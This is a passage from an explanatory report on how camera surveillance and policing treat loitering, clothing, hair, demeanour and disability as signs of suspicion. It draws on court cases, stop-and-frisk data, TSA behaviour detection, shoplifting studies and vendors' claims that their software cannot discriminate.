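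Dahir and colleagues suggest that white newcomers use cameras to control the people around them. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it, because a street image doesn't show who owns a camera, whether it works or who watches the footage. The detector found only about 63% of the cameras in a test set. It also couldn't detect indoor cameras, so the results may not apply to shops and station halls. They do matter for loitering rules on the street, because if two people each wait outdoors for 15 minutes a day, the one in a mixed neighbourhood is more likely to be in front of a camera.

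### Loitering as an offence

Police arrested people for lingering long before they had cameras. English vagrancy laws, which go back to the Middle Ages, punished people for being poor and idle, and the American colonies copied them. After the Civil War, Southern states used vagrancy laws to arrest freed Black people who had no employer and force them to work.

In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the US Supreme Court considered a Florida city's ordinance that made it a crime to be a "habitual loafer" or to stroll from place to place without a lawful purpose. One defendant, Jimmy Lee Smith, had been waiting with a companion on a weekday morning for a friend who was going to lend them a car so that they could apply for a job. They walked back and forth along two blocks looking for the friend. Wary shopkeepers called the police, who arrested both men. An automated detector that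 counts changes of direction might well have flagged their pacing. The Court struck down the ordinance because it did not give people fair notice of what it prohibited and because it encouraged arbitrary arrests.

Chicago tried a narrower law in 1992. If an officer reasonably believed that someone in a group was a gang member, and the group stayed in one place "with no apparent purpose", the officer had to order everyone in it to leave. Anyone who disobeyed committed an offence. In about three years, police issued more than 89,000 orders and made more than 42,000 arrests. The Supreme Court struck this law down as well, in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999). Justice Stevens gave the example of a gang member and his father standing near a baseball stadium. Whether they planned to rob a fan or hoped to see a famous player, the officer had to order them to leave if their purpose wasn't apparent.

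The British equivalent was the "sus" law, part of the Vagrancy Act 1824, which let police arrest a "suspected person" for loitering with intent to commit a serious offence. The evidence of two police officers was often enough to convict, and the offence did not require a victim. In London in the late 1970s, roughly four in ten of those arrested under the law were Black, although Black people made up a few percent of the population. If their share was 5%, they were about 13 times as likely as other Londoners to be arrested under it. Parliament abolished the offence in 1981, after a long campaign by Black Londoners and riots in Brixton that spring.

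A 60-second limit is more precise than these laws were, but it still covers a lot of harmless waiting. Whoever receives the alert also decides how to respond, and may offer one person help and have another removed. The American rulings do not prevent this, because they concern what the state may punish as a crime. A shop can set any time limit without making loitering an offence, and police need separate legal grounds to stop someone.

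### Loitering as a reason to search

Loitering is still an official reason for police surveillance in the United States. Flock has more than 120,000 cameras, and police who search them must choose the type of offence from a menu. One option is "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations". In September 2026, Biddle (2026), in *Cops Are Using Flock to Spy on People*, reported that logs from the police in Plano, a small town in Illinois, contained more than 1,200 searches in this category. (Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches*, gave 1,200 as the number of cameras, but one search can cover thousands of cameras.)

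Many of the searches were for particular number plates, and others were for people on foot. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported that police can also search for people by their clothing. In LaGrange, Georgia, police searched over 15,000 Flock systems after someone had been "lingering at a stop sign" late at night. A search from Tennessee covered more than 17,000 cameras and concerned a suspicious person at the site of a planned protest. Most of the loitering searches that Biddle reviewed had no case number. In these examples, a person had decided that someone was lingering and an officer then used the cameras to find out more, and nothing suggests that software had timed anyone.

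The figure of 1,200 is hard to scale up to a national total. Biddle called it a tiny fraction of that total, because the logs cover only searches that included Plano's cameras. But a single search often covers thousands of towns, so Plano's logs already include many searches that had nothing to do with Plano. Adding up the logs of different towns would count the same search many times. Have I Been Flocked?, a campaign site that collects the logs, lists more than 243 million searches of all kinds. Biddle found only hundreds more loitering searches there, so loitering seems to be a rare reason for a search, at least among the reasons police record.

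Those recorded reasons often don't show whether an officer meant curfew, loitering or vagrancy, because the menu combines the three. Until January 2026, officers typed their own reasons, which could be even less informative. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that the system accepted "hehehe". But typed reasons could also expose discrimination. The digital rights group EFF found searches that gave "Roma", or a slur for Roma people, as the reason. An officer with the same motive could now pick the loitering category, and the log would not show the motive. Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* reports that Flock also told its customers it would remove number plates, officers' names and typed reasons from the logs it shares across its network.

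Police can also learn much more about someone from a search than that they were standing around. *Disproportionate by Default*, van Pelt's analysis for the same campaign site, describes a search for a "Suspicious Person on Campus" and another with the reason "stranger danger", both of which went back 30 days. Across all searches with a recorded time span, the average was just over 18 days. A month of sightings can show roughly where a driver lives and works, and van Pelt points out that in a segregated area this often indicates the driver's race.

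## Clothing, hair and other visible appearance

Police and shop staff can also search footage by a person's appearance. Any camera can record clothing and hair, and some clothing and hairstyles reveal religion or race far better than dwell time does.

### How software describes appearance

Many systems attach a fixed set of labels to each person. A model estimates from a cropped picture how likely each label, such as "hat" or "backpack", is to apply. Labels that pass a threshold go into the record, where an operator can search for them or use them in a rule. *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025) presents a collection of pictures with 65 labels in ten categories. Besides hair, clothing, bags and accessories, the categories include gender and age, which many discrimination laws protect directly. They also include assistive devices, and a label for a wheelchair or a white cane is close to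 a label for disability.

The labels are much more reliable for some garments than for others. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) gives percentages for each label, which work out to these counts of pictures:

| Label | Pictures showing it | Of these, labelled correctly | Other pictures given the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeans | 1,515 | 1,327 | 221 |
| Hat | 73 | 53 | 11 |
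| Skirt | 149 | 70 | 56 |
| Sweater | 673 | 303 | 479 |

In this test, a rule about sweaters would mostly have flagged people who weren't wearing one. *Real-time pedestrian attribute recognition with YOLOv8 and ResNet18* (2026) warns that errors may also vary across demographic groups, particularly when a model infers gender or age from clothing, body shape or blurry pictures.

A fixed list of labels also leaves things out. In the 2025 test, the labels for the head were bald head, long hair, black hair, hat and glasses. A turban or headscarf had no label of its own, so the model could only label it a hat or miss it.

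Free-text search removes that limit, so an operator can search for a headscarf even if no developer thought of including one. The operator types a description, and the software typically converts the words and every picture into lists of numbers, then returns the pictures whose numbers are closest to those of the description.

### What police type into Flock

Flock Safety markets a free-text search tool called FreeForm to police and shops' security teams. The company's *Flock FreeForm* suggests "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" as a query and offers alerts when a match appears. Searches for people run on video cameras, not on number-plate readers.

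In July 2026, 404 Media reported that US police had used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to look for particular people. Officers searched for "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat", and others searched for tattoos or specific sports shirts. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. One, relayed in Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*, began "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair".

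Flock says that it blocks such searches. Crimmins (2026), in *How do you solve a problem like Flock?*, quoted a company statement from September that people could search for visible features such as shirt colour or glasses, but not for race, skin tone or ethnicity. The searches that 404 Media found may have come before the block or got past it, or the logs may include searches that the system refused. A filter on words for race does little about proxies, because an officer can still type "blonde hair" instead of "white". Similarly, a filter that blocks "Muslim" makes little difference unless it also blocks "headscarf".

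### A described suspect and a suspicious garment

If a witness saw a thief run off in a black hooded top, looking for that garment helps to identify a particular person. A shop that sends an alert for every black hooded top instead treats the garment as a sign that the wearer may steal.

Even a genuine description fits many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people pass the cameras in the hour after a theft and the description fits 2% of them. At least 19 of those 20 people are innocent. If the description includes the thief's race, the innocent matches will all appear to be of that race too. But someone can check the reason for the search, and it should end when police find the thief or run out of leads. The alert for hooded tops has no such end, and it flags regular customers again on every visit.

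A search for a suspect can turn into a rule about clothing if it keeps running. By the next day the thief may have changed clothes, while other people are still wearing black hooded tops, so a match is much weaker evidence than it was in the first hour. Flock's software makes this easy to overlook. TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* recounts that WIRED reporters found a "watch list" that monitors part of a city until someone fitting a description appears. The description can be as general as "person wearing scrubs". If such an entry isn't tied to a crime, it is a rule about clothing.

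### How closely appearance tracks a group

Religious dress comes closest to revealing which group a person belongs to. Few people outside a religion wear its headscarf or turban, so, as in the earlier calculation, a wearer almost certainly belongs to the group. An observer can still mistake one religion for another. For example, a guard who is prejudiced against Muslims might follow a Sikh customer after taking the customer's turban for a sign of Islam, and the mistake does not make this any less harmful to the customer.

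People of any race can wear dreadlocks, braids and cornrows, but these hairstyles are much more common among Black people, for reasons of both hair texture and culture. How strongly they indicate race depends on the local population. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that dreadlocks are 50 times as common among Black people as among others. In a city where 13% of residents are Black, 88% of the people with dreadlocks would be Black. In a town where 2% of residents are Black, only about half would be.

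Hooded tops and sportswear are much weaker proxies for race, because so many people of every racial group wear them. They are probably better indicators of age, and perhaps of income. Their connection with race may depend more on how observers judge the wearer than on who wears them.

### Whether clothing looks more threatening on some people

After a neighbourhood watch volunteer shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager, in Florida in 2012, some people suggested that his hoodie had made him look more dangerous. Kahn and Davies (2017), in *What Influences Shooter Bias?*, tested the idea with a computer task in which participants decide quickly whether to "shoot" the person on the screen. Participants' errors showed a bias against Black people dressed in clothes widely seen as threatening, and the bias was smaller when the clothes looked safe. The participants were students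 at UCLA, according to Portland State University's *PSU Study*, so trained officers might respond differently.

Another experiment suggests that hoodies also attract attention because people associate them with poverty. For *Students Wearing Police Uniforms Exhibit Biased Attention toward Individuals Wearing Hoodies*, researchers in Canada had students sort shapes while showing them distracting pictures of Black faces, white faces, people in suits or people in hoodies. They used suits to suggest wealth and hoodies to suggest poverty, and reported a bias in attention towards hoodies. If security guards' attention works the same way, wearing a hoodie will count against poor customers of every race.

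Not every garment has such an effect. *The influence of face mask color on perceptions* asked about 250 people to rate how threatening a Black or a white man seemed in a black mask, a blue surgical mask or no mask. Neither the mask nor the man's race significantly changed the ratings. Ratings of a still picture may miss a bias that appears in split-second decisions, and a mask may mean less to people than a hoodie does.

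These experiments tested people, not software, but if guards see the same hooded top as more threatening on a Black customer, they may respond differently to identical alerts depending on the customer's race.

### New York's loitering-for-prostitution law

For decades, New York police used clothing as evidence of a person's intent. A 1976 state law made it an offence to linger in public and repeatedly beckon to, stop or talk to passers-by or drivers for the purpose of prostitution. Officers had to infer that purpose from what they could see, and their pre-printed forms included a box for "provocative or revealing clothing". The box worked much like an attribute label, except that each officer decided what it meant. New York City Bar Association's *Report on Legislation* (2020) describes arrests of women who wore jeans and a tank top, or a hoodie with tight trousers.

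Police made 9,565 arrests under the law in 1977. By 2017 the figure for New York City had fallen to 50, but it rose to 139 in 2018. New York State Senate's *State Senate Passes Hoylman Bill to Repeal 'Walking While Trans' Ban* (2021) reports that 91% of those arrested in 2018 were Black or Latino and 80% were women. New York State Assembly's *Assemblywoman Jean-Pierre Helps Repeal ‘Walking While Trans’ Loitering Law* splits the 91% into 49% Black women and 42% Latinas, which can't be right if only 80% were women. The law's nickname came from complaints that officers took transgender women for sex workers because of how they looked, but there are no good figures on how many transgender women they arrested.

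Clothing alone may not explain the disparity. Police concentrated these arrests in neighbourhoods where most residents were people of colour, and cited earlier arrests there as a reason to suspect other women.

In 2018, after a lawsuit by women who had been arrested, the police issued new guidance saying that gender, gender identity, clothing and location were "not sufficient alone or together to establish probable cause", the level of evidence that US police need for an arrest. *Your Cervix is Showing* (Mogulescu, 2020) examined nearly 50 arrests from the next four months and found that more than half of the charging documents still mentioned clothing. One listed a "black jacket, blue jeans, and grey boots".

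The guidance still let an officer cite a skirt as long as the report also described some conduct, such as talking to several men. Mogulescu, who had been one of the women's lawyers, reads the guidance more strictly, as a ban on considering clothes. If a shop told its staff never to act on clothing alone but left clothing in the alerts, they could likewise still act partly on clothing. New York repealed the law in February 2021.

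### Hair, turbans and headscarves in court

In the United States, much of the law on appearance depends on whether a person can change the feature in question. Catastrophe Management Solutions, an Alabama company, offered Chastity Jones, a Black woman, a job at a call centre but withdrew the offer when she refused to cut off her dreadlocks. A manager had said dreadlocks "tend to get messy", according to the petition the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2018) later filed for her with the Supreme Court. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued the company for disparate treatment.

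The agency lost in *EEOC v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016). The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, protects people's "immutable characteristics, but not their cultural practices", as quoted in Mintz's *Employer’s No Dreadlock Policy Did Not Violate Title VII, Says Eleventh Circuit* (2016). On this view, an employer may not reject someone for the natural texture of Black hair but may reject them for how they style it. The Eleventh Circuit (2017) refused to rehear the case, over a dissent, and the Supreme Court declined to take it.

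Turner (2020), in *On Locs, “Race,” and Title VII*, criticises the judges for relying on mid-twentieth-century dictionaries, which treated race as biological rather than socially constructed. The court's test also fits badly with how proxies work, because an employer or a camera system could infer just as much about Jones's race from her hair even though she could have cut it. This problem does not arise for religious dress, at least at work, because Title VII defines religion to include religious practice.

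More than 20 states have since passed CROWN Acts, starting with California in 2019. These laws define race to include hair texture and styles such as braids, locks and twists. Many cover only jobs and schools, so they don't help a shopper whom a guard follows because of an alert about dreadlocks. New York and New Jersey added the wider definition to general discrimination laws that also apply to shops. Title VII covers only employment, so the 2016 ruling does not bind a court hearing a shopper's claim under another law, though the court might find its reasoning persuasive.

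The House of Lords took a different approach in the British case *Mandla v Dowell Lee* (1983). A private school in Birmingham had refused to admit a Sikh boy unless he stopped wearing a turban and cut his hair. Britain then had no general law against religious discrimination, so the family had to show that Sikhs were an ethnic group. The judges agreed that they were, because Sikhs have a long shared history and their own cultural traditions. The school argued that the boy could comply by taking the turban off. The judges held that "can comply" in the law meant able to comply in practice while keeping the group's customs, and they found the rule unlawful.

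That reasoning protects changeable features of appearance that the American court left unprotected. In 2011 the High Court applied indirect discrimination law to a London school's ban on cornrows and ruled for the pupil. The Equality Act 2010, which now covers both race and religion, applies to shops, transport operators and police as well as schools. A customer in a turban could therefore challenge a shop's rule that triggers an alert for head coverings, and the shop would have to justify the rule.

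The EU's leading headscarf cases concern employment. In *Achbita* (2017), a Belgian security company dismissed a receptionist under a rule against all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a rule is not direct discrimination if the employer applies it to everyone. The rule may still be indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it, for instance by a consistent policy of neutrality towards customers. *WABE* (2021), which concerned a German nursery and a chain of chemists, tightened the test for justification by requiring employers to show a genuine need for neutrality. The court also held that a ban on only large or conspicuous signs can be direct discrimination, because it affects people whose religion requires a particular garment.

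The directive behind both rulings does not cover customers. EU law on goods and services prohibits discrimination by ethnic origin but not by religion, so a woman whom a shop's software flags for her headscarf must rely on national law if her complaint is about religion. Germany's equality act, for example, prohibits religious discrimination in everyday purchases. Someone who only walks past the shop's camera may have no claim under that act, because she isn't trying to buy anything.

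## Demeanour, gesture and movement

Police, guards and some camera software treat demeanour, meaning how people carry themselves and move, as a sign of what they intend. Anyone can check whether a shopper is wearing a turban, but two guards watching the same clip may disagree about whether the shopper looks nervous. Demeanour is a legitimate predictor if it predicts theft well. If it doesn't, the observer is partly guessing, and the guess may draw on the person's race or disability.

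### "Furtive movements" in New York

The largest record of suspicion based on demeanour comes from the New York police. After each stop, officers had to fill in a form and tick boxes for their reasons, including "Furtive Movements". Scheindlin (2013), the federal judge in *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, drew on the forms from 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Police made no arrest and issued no summons in 88% of these stops. Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated the constitutional rights of the people its officers stopped.

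From 2004 to 2009, officers ticked "furtive movements" on 42% of stop forms, excluding stops that began with a radio message. The box was a poor sign of crime, as stops were 18% more likely to end in an arrest when officers left it blank.

Testimony at the trial helps explain why. One officer said furtive movements included changing direction, "walking in a certain way", looking over a shoulder, adjusting a belt, fidgeting, shaking and stuttering. Another described someone who sits on a bench outside a building, then bends down and quickly stands up. Almost anyone does some of these things in a day, so an officer who already wants to stop a person can usually find such a movement.

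From 2010 to June 2012, officers ticked the "furtive movements" box in 48% of their stops of Black people, 45% of stops of Hispanic people and 40% of stops of white people. Scheindlin saw no evidence that Black people's movements are objectively more furtive, and suggested that unconscious bias could explain the gap. Different habits in different precincts might also explain part of it.

The racial gap in how often police ticked "furtive movements" is small compared with the racial gap in stops. Black people made up 23% of residents but 52% of stops, while white people made up 33% of residents and 10% of stops. Relative to population, police stopped Black people about 7.5 times as often as white people. For stops where police ticked furtive movements, the ratio was about nine.

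The forms are also an imperfect guide to what officers noticed, and officers seem to have learned which reasons would be accepted. In one three-month sample, an officer ticked the same four boxes on 99% of his forms. Across the city, officers ticked "high crime area" about 55% of the time, regardless of how much crime the area had.

Some of the vocabulary has changed since the ruling. *Whack-A-Mole Reasonable Suspicion*, a law review article, traces the rise of "blading" after criticism of "furtive movements" and "nervousness". Blading can mean turning to look at an officer while walking away, standing as if to hide a weapon, or standing as if about to attack. Mejia (2026), in *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing*, reviewed 146 decisions by New York's appeal courts from the decade after *Floyd*. In over 75% of them, the courts relied on vague factors such as furtive movement, flight,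 blading or a high-crime area to justify what police did. Most such appeals come from people on whom police found something, so they reveal little about how often officers stop innocent people for the same reasons.

Court decisions and forms also don't capture stops that officers never wrote down. ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), which went to the court in the *Floyd* case twelve years after the ruling, still had to address undocumented stops.

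### Which reasons predicted a weapon

An arrest after a stop may have nothing to do with the officer's original suspicion. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) avoided this problem in *Precinct or Prejudice?* by checking whether officers found a weapon in each of the 760,502 New York stops made on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon from 2008 to 2012. Most of the weapons found were knives.

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the police stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested it on those from 2011 and 2012. The model used what an officer could have known beforehand, such as the place, the time, the person's build and the reasons for the stop recorded on the form. Given one stop that had produced a weapon and one that had not, it rated the first as more likely to produce one 83% of the time. Officers found a weapon in 3% of the later stops. For 43% of all the later stops, the model estimated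 the chance of finding one at less than 1%.

Goel and colleagues then built a simpler model from 18 of the boxes, the precinct and the type of location. Each ticked box adds a weight α to the logarithm of the odds of finding a weapon, which multiplies the odds by e^α. They did not allow negative weights, so a weight of zero means that the box either added nothing to the prediction or was associated with lower odds of finding a weapon.

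| Reason on the form | Weight | Odds of a weapon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious object | 2.6 | 13 |
| Sights and sounds of criminal activity | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Suspicious bulge | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Ongoing investigation | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Witness report | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| The other 13, including furtive movements | 0 | 1 |

The predictive reasons mostly concern an object or an event, and furtive movements dropped out of the model. Officers completed the forms after the search, so an officer who had just found a knife could easily remember a suspicious object, which would make that box look more predictive than it was. The model also compares only people whom police stopped, so it can't rule out that furtive movements distinguish armed people from ordinary passers-by, though it gives no reason to think so.

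Police found a weapon in 11% of stops of white people, 3.6% of stops of Hispanic people and 2.5% of stops of Black people. Much of the difference came from geography, since police stopped people on weaker grounds in high-crime areas and public housing, where more Black and Hispanic people live. But Goel and colleagues also used the model to predict how often police would have found a weapon if they had stopped white people in the same circumstances as the Black people, and the rate was 3.8%. They concluded that officers had required less evidence to stop a Black person.

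### Behaviour detection at US airports

The New York officers had no common definition of a furtive movement, but the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tried to give its staff one. In 2007 it began the national roll-out of SPOT, a programme in which trained officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. By 2012 it had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme.

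*Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how officers scored passengers on behaviour and appearance. They watched the average passenger for less than 30 seconds. Passengers who scored above a threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and some casual questions, which took about 13 minutes. Officers called the police if they found something like a forged document or if the passenger then scored enough further points.

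GAO looked at four reviews that together covered more than 400 studies of lie detection. People who judged by behaviour were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppose this accuracy is the same for liars and honest people, and one passenger in 1,000 has something to hide (an invented figure). A verdict of "deceptive" then multiplies the odds by 54/46, or about 1.17, so about 1.17 in every 1,000 passengers whom officers single out would have something to hide.

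The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, objected that most of these studies tested trivial lies in laboratories, whereas an attacker at an airport has far more at stake. It added that SPOT looked for fear and stress, not lies. GAO answered that some of the studies did involve high stakes, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. The department's second objection is also weak, because many people at an airport are afraid of flying or of missing their plane.

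The department's own evidence was a 2011 study, which reported that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were more common among passengers who were found with forged documents or prohibited items, or who were arrested by police. GAO reanalysed the data and found that 20 of the 41 signs were less common in at least one of these groups. It considered the records too unreliable to settle the matter.

The same study found SPOT between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the outcome measured. The comparison unfairly favoured SPOT. Officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. Those passengers also started with few or no points, while SPOT passengers had already passed the first threshold and so needed fewer additional signs to be referred to the police, who alone could arrest them.

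GAO also described a small 2010 study of a similar programme abroad. Passengers whom officers had chosen for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers chosen at random. The two groups also looked different, so the researchers repeated the comparison with passengers who matched the first group in physical attributes, and the difference disappeared. They attributed the original result more to profiling than to the observation of behaviour.

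The TSA's SPOT database had no field for race, so it is hard to establish whether American officers also profiled people by race. GAO interviewed 25 randomly chosen officers, of whom 20 said they had not witnessed profiling and five said it was happening at their airport. An internal investigation at Newark concluded that one manager had directed some profiling, and the TSA fired the manager. In Boston, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found no sign that officers had profiled by race to meet quotas, but did find evidence of "appearance profiling".

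The TSA later shortened its list to 36 signs, including the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), valid evidence supported only eight of them. Of the 178 sources the TSA cited, 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. This does not prove that the other 28 signs are useless. The TSA had cut the programme's funding by then, but GAO reported afterwards that the TSA still had no data on whether behaviour detection worked.

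### Watching shoppers in Atlanta

Shoplifting is much more common than terrorism, so researchers can observe enough of it to test which cues work. In *Who Actually Steals?* (Dabney, Hollinger and Dugan, 2004), observers used closed-circuit cameras to secretly watch 1,365 shoppers in an Atlanta drug store. The results therefore don't depend on shops' own records of theft, which are inherently biased.

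University of Florida's *Study shows shoplifters more readily identified by behavior, not race* (2005) reports that behaviour was a better guide than race to who was shoplifting, and that men stole more often than women, contrary to what the trade believed. Slightly more than 8% of the shoppers in the one shop studied, or roughly 110 people, stole something. That is a small sample for estimates about any particular group, but the result supports companies that want to look at behaviour instead of suspecting groups.

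Dabney, Dugan and colleagues later recalled that the cost of the study forced them to change its design midway, so shoppers were no longer selected properly at random. Their 2006 paper, *Impact of Implicit Stereotyping on Offender Profiling*, examined how the observers chose whom to follow. The observers tended to rely on cultural stereotypes about who steals, despite training, a standard form for selecting people by behaviour alone, and explicit instructions to ignore demographics. The researchers had to correct for this bias statistically, so their conclusions depend partly on how well the correction worked.

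Behaviour can thus predict theft better than group membership, but people who try to judge by behaviour end up judging by group. Scheindlin cited a similar result from Savannah, Georgia, where police officers were more likely to view minority suspects with suspicion for reasons other than behaviour, even though they knew social scientists were watching them. Shop guards usually have no form to follow and no researcher checking their choices.

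### Where behavioural cues can be fairer

Software can follow a form more consistently than the Atlanta observers did. A program that tests whether a hand moves from a shelf to a pocket can apply the same test to every shopper, and the shop can count the program's mistakes. The guard's hunch that it replaces may be much worse. Goel, Perelman and Shroff similarly argue that algorithms can help police reduce bias in stops.

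Using the New York data, Goel, Rao and Shroff turned their simpler model into a rule that officers could apply on the street. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sights and sounds of crime and one for a suspicious bulge. An officer would stop someone only if the total reached a threshold for that area. They estimated that officers using the rule would have found half of the weapons with 8% of the stops. Black people accounted for 61% of all the weapon stops in 2011 and 2012, but for 49% of the tenth with the highest scores.

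A similar change occurred without the rule. After the court rulings and the election of a mayor who opposed the tactic, weapon stops in the last four months of 2013 fell 88% from a year earlier, and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%.

The scoring rule filters people whom an officer has already decided to stop, so nobody knows how it would perform if cameras applied it to everyone who walks past. A single threshold for the whole city did considerably worse than local ones, and a vendor that ships the same settings to every shop may have the same problem.

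Reid, Coleman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Using Social Signals to Predict Shoplifting* that a theft detector should use cues that people can read and check. They hand-labelled videos of thefts and ordinary purchases for 16 "social signals", such as whether a shopper had companions or was near staff, and trained models on the labels. Shoplifters had an average of 0.79 companions, compared with 0.31 for other shoppers. Using companions as a signal may help to catch organised gangs, but it would also count against families and groups of teenagers.

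Their labels exposed a problem that a less transparent model could have hidden. One signal was clothing that hides a person's appearance, such as a hood or cap. Among women, the honest shoppers wore such clothing more often than the thieves. Reid and colleagues suggest that more of the videos without thefts came from countries where women traditionally wear headscarves. A model trained directly on this footage might have learned to treat a headscarf as a sign of honesty, or as a sign of theft if the imbalance had been reversed.

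The listed signals also included gender and baggy clothes, so a company's statement that its product analyses "behaviour" is worth checking against the product's actual inputs.

### People who expect suspicion

Thieves know others may be watching them. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which shoplifters wore eye-tracking cameras during a simulated theft and afterwards explained what they had been thinking. They often took care to keep the expression people expect of a shopper. Honest customers have no reason to control their expression in this way, even if some have good reason to feel uneasy.

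In a survey cited by VentureBeat, 80% of Black shoppers reported experiencing racial stigma and stereotypes while shopping. VentureBeat suggests that people who feel watched may look nervous, and software may treat their nervousness as suspicious.

In *Stereotype Threat and Racial Differences in Citizens' Experiences of Police Encounters*, Najdowski, Bottoms and Goff (2015) asked Black and white men to imagine meeting a police officer. The Black men were more likely to expect that the officer would see them as criminals because of their race. Men who expected this also tended to predict that they would feel more anxious, try harder to control their behaviour, and behave more in ways that police commonly find suspicious. Because the men were predicting their own reactions, the experiment does not measure how nervous they would look in a real encounter.

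An invented example shows what follows if the effect is real. Take two groups of 1,000 shoppers, each with 10 thieves, of whom six look nervous. In the first group, 10% of honest shoppers look nervous. In the second, 20% do, because they expect a guard to follow them. A detector that recognises nervousness perfectly produces these results:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about thieves | 6 | 6 |
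| Alerts about honest shoppers | 99 | 198 |
| Hit rate | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The second group steals no more than the first, but its honest members trigger twice as many alerts, even though the detector correctly identifies who is nervous and applies the same standard to everyone.

Hit rates are harder to interpret if innocent Black people are more often nervous around police. Goel, Rao and Shroff interpreted a lower hit rate for Black people as a sign that officers had stopped them on less evidence, but an officer who stopped every nervous person, regardless of race, could produce the same pattern. The burden on innocent people would be just as unequal, but training the officer to be impartial would not remove it, and the department would have to stop using nervousness as a cue.

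Other behavioural cues could have the same defect. Reid and colleagues report that shoplifters often keep away from staff, but a customer whom staff have followed before might do the same. A shopper who notices extra attention after one alert may also become more nervous, which could lead to another alert.

### Disability

Several behaviours on the New York officer's list can be symptoms. Parkinson's disease can cause shaking, a stammer is a speech disorder, and people with Tourette syndrome may make sudden movements they can't fully control. Someone touching their waistband may be checking an insulin pump. The TSA's list had the same problem, since many medical conditions affect how people swallow or how far their eyelids open.

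The US Department of Justice warns that people may mistake a stagger or slurred speech for drunkenness when the cause is a neurological disability or low blood sugar, according to VentureBeat.

Camera software could misjudge people with a prosthetic leg or a limp if it learned what normal walking looks like from people without disabilities. In 2018 a co-founder of Standard Cognition, a company that makes technology for shops without checkouts, told *The New York Times* that people about to steal take longer strides and look at the door. The company had hired 100 actors to teach its software how shoppers behave. It has since told VentureBeat that it does not monitor for shoplifting and never has. A system that did use stride length could misjudge disabled people even if their faces and clothes were removed from the picture, because their gait would still be visible.

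Autistic people can face a similar problem even if their gait is not unusual. Lim, Young and Brewer (2022), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, filmed interviews with 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic people and showed them to 1,410 members of the public. Viewers judged the autistic people more deceptive and less credible. The study did not test behaviour in shops, but avoiding eye contact and repetitive movements, which are common in autism, also fit popular ideas of how a guilty person behaves. If people who hold those ideas label the training footage, a model can learn the same associations.

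No one knows how often shop software flags disabled customers. A vendor can test roughly for differences by skin colour using footage it already has. To test for differences by disability, it would have to recruit disabled people, because many disabilities are invisible on video and each may affect only a few people in a test set.

### Reading emotions from faces

Some products try to detect feelings directly. VaakEye, from the Japanese company Vaak, reportedly monitors shoppers' facial expressions along with their movements, clothing and many other features. AI Guardsman, another Japanese system, looks for customers who nervously check their surroundings. One of its makers, NTT East, admitted that it sometimes flags people who put goods back and employees who are restocking shelves. The company also argued that the system couldn't discriminate because it doesn't look for pre-registered individuals.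 That responds to concerns about face recognition, but the system could still flag some groups of strangers more than others.

Emotion-reading software usually sorts faces into categories such as anger, fear or happiness. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the science and finds the link between expressions and feelings too weak and variable to support such confident readings. People scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

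The readings can also differ by race. *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial systems on 400 photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, though this difference disappeared as their smiles widened. Most people comparing prices in a shop have a fairly neutral expression, and Microsoft's system showed its bias on expressions like these.

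Both systems date from 2018, and posed portraits are much clearer than footage from a ceiling camera, so the differences may not be the same size in current products. But newer systems can still involve judging emotion. A vision-language model prompted to look for "panic", like the one in *MoG-VLM*, has to infer panic from how each person looks.

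## Whether a system that never sees race can discriminate

Companies that sell camera software often respond to concerns about racial bias by saying what the software doesn't use. When Kayser-Bril asked suppliers of European police forces how they avoid discrimination, a spokesperson for BriefCam, whose customers include police in Warsaw and Roubaix, replied that the software could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. Fraunhofer IOSB, the German research institute whose software Mannheim uses, answered that it models body shapes in three dimensions and analyses movements, not images. Veesion's co-founder said that "the algorithm doesn't care about what people look like", SAN reported, and the company called its assessment of shoppers "purely objective" in an interview with the investment firm Verve Ventures. NTT East defended its system by saying that it "does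 not find pre-registered individuals", VentureBeat reported.

Some researchers make the same claim. *Contracting Skeletal Kinematics for Human-Related Video Anomaly Detection* (Flaborea, D'Amely di Melendugno and colleagues, 2023) states that COSKAD, a detector that works only on pose data, "cannot exploit biases related to skin color, gender, or clothing style". *Normalizing Flows for Human Pose Anomaly Detection* (2022) says that a similar model "prevents bias against distinct minority groups".

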